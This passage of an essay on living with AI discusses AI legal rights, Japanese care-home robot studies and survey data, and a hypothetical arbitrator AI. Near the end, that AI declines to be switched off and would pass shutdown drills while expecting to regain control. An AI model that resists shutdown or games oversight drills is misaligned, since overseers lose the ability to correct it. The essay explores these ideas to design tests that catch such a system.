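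Trade also stops protecting people once they have nothing to sell, as in the repeated game where an AI could earn just as much alone. Salib and Goldstein expect this to happen later than most people think. An AI that was better than humans at everything would still have limited time and computing power, and might gain by paying people to maintain its server farms while it did more valuable work. But if the AI were short of energy, which people need to live, the energy used to keep them alive could be worth more to it than their work. This is a serious exception, because AI already uses a great deal of electricity.

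These rights would give AI less than the sovereignty Yamakawa has in mind, and people would keep some power to correct AI through the courts. Granting these rights would still be a large change. Salib and Goldstein doubt that companies would give their obsolete systems bank accounts unless the law required it.

### Care robots at Sakura

Japan has already tried living with machines on a smaller scale. The anthropologist James Wright, who also interviewed the drafters of Japan's AI principles, spent seven months at a nursing home in Kanagawa Prefecture that he calls Sakura. The home tried three robots for six weeks each: Hug, which lifts people; Paro, a furry seal that responds to touch and speech; and Pepper, a humanoid that helped with recreation.

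Staff at Sakura lifted residents by hand and most had back pain, but Wright told Danely, in *Relatives and Robots*, that Hug was perhaps the robot they rejected most. They wanted to care for people with their own hands, and one said that the machine moved residents "like a piece of luggage". The robots also created work, because somebody had to clean, store, update and move them. Some residents did not mind the machines or welcomed them, especially Paro, according to Anne Allison's review of *Robots Won't Save Japan*, Wright's 2023 book. The director decided that none of the three had saved enough labour, and the home stopped using them. Sakura later bought robot vacuum cleaners, which did a job the staff disliked.

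The robots failed to benefit the staff, but the home did well on several of the other requirements. Staff objected and the director listened, anyone could switch the robots off, and the home could manage without them. By Hamada's standard, the staff's objections were a healthy friction, although they came late. The engineers had developed the robots without asking care workers what they needed, so the staff could only accept or refuse a finished product.

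Harmony with "humanity" was difficult even within one care home, because people disagreed about the robots. Residents who enjoyed Paro lost access to it, partly because staff thought robots interfered with personal care. The staff may have been right, but a fair process would also have given weight to what those residents wanted. Nothing suggests that Paro had interests of its own to consider, although care workers spent time looking after it.

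#### Newer evidence

Larger studies have found more favourable results for robots. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) used a 2017 national survey of nursing homes. Simply comparing homes with and without robots could mislead, because well-run homes may be more likely to buy them. The study therefore used the fact that only some prefectures subsidised robots, typically paying half the price up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000).

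Homes that adopted robots had less trouble keeping staff. They also had about 28 per cent more care workers and 39 per cent more nurses, according to *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, a summary from the researchers' centre at Stanford, Shorenstein APARC. All the extra staff were on flexible, often part-time contracts. Such contracts might suit a parent of small children but be bad for someone who needs a full wage, so the result does not show whether the gains were fair.

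In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024) linked robots to fewer pressure sores and less use of restraints. Care workers in homes with robots also shifted their effort towards "human touch" tasks, which is almost the opposite of what Wright saw. Engineers Ireland reports that the study used surveys from 2020 and 2022, so the robots may have been better by then. A national average can also hide homes like Sakura. But Lee and colleagues also found more falls in homes with robots that help residents move about. If a resident breaks a hip while trying to be more independent, that harm matters even though it isn't catastrophic.

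In a further trial of Paro, *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026) compared one hour a week with the robot to three hours a week in six group homes for people with dementia. After a month, the caregivers' burden score had fallen by 2.8 points in the three-hour group and risen by 0.5 in the one-hour group. The difference in residents' symptoms was not statistically significant. The trial had no group without a robot, the pandemic ended it early, and one of the researchers works at the institute that developed Paro. The researchers also excluded residents who disliked the seal, which was considerate but means the trial cannot show how a home should treat people who object.

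Most care homes can still refuse robots. A 2019 study that Allison cites found that only about 10 per cent of more than 9,000 facilities had introduced any. In a survey by Fukuoka Prefecture in autumn 2025, 18.6 per cent of care providers used them, another 8.9 per cent had partly introduced them, and 58.2 per cent had none. Only about one provider in six replied, and those with robots may have been more likely to do so.

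Staff shortages may leave care homes less free to refuse robots. The Welfare and Medical Service Agency (2026), a public lender, found that 64 per cent of 935 special nursing homes were short of staff. The average shortage was 5.5 people, up from 3.6 a year earlier. A director with five empty posts cannot send back a lifting robot as easily as Sakura's director did. To keep that choice open, the government would have to make care work attractive enough to fill the empty posts.

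### The arbitrator

A hypothetical AI settles every dispute in a country, from garden fences to wages. Nearly everyone is satisfied with it, including most of those it rules against. But when engineers try to switch it off for maintenance, they can't, because it runs on too many computers and declines to stop.

Suppose an AI system decides court cases. It has caused no catastrophe, people are better off, and auditors find that poor people win as often as rich people in similar disputes. The system has far more than legal standing. But nobody can correct it, and if the old courts have closed, people have no alternative to it.

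People's satisfaction with the arbitrator is weak evidence that nothing needs correcting, because an AI that talks to everyone about their disputes has many chances to influence what they regard as fair. People's needs will also change, and a child born under the arbitrator, who never agreed to it, might grow up to want human judges again. Yamakawa might still count the arbitrator as a success, since his transition ends with AI in the lead.

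It is less clear whether the arbitrator leaves room for disagreement. People can argue with it and may often persuade it. If so, they have some chance of changing what it does, as harmony in the working sense requires. But they have that chance only as long as the arbitrator chooses to consider their arguments.

The country could have discovered the problem earlier with a yearly drill. For one week, while everyone was still content, officials would order the AI to stop and let people settle their own disputes. If it refused, they would find out before they needed it to obey. If it stopped but the courts could not cope, they would know that the country was losing its ability to live without the AI.

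A clever AI trying to stay in charge could pass every drill because it would expect to regain control within a week. Officials would learn more by permanently returning one region to human judges, because the AI would have to give up control there to obey.
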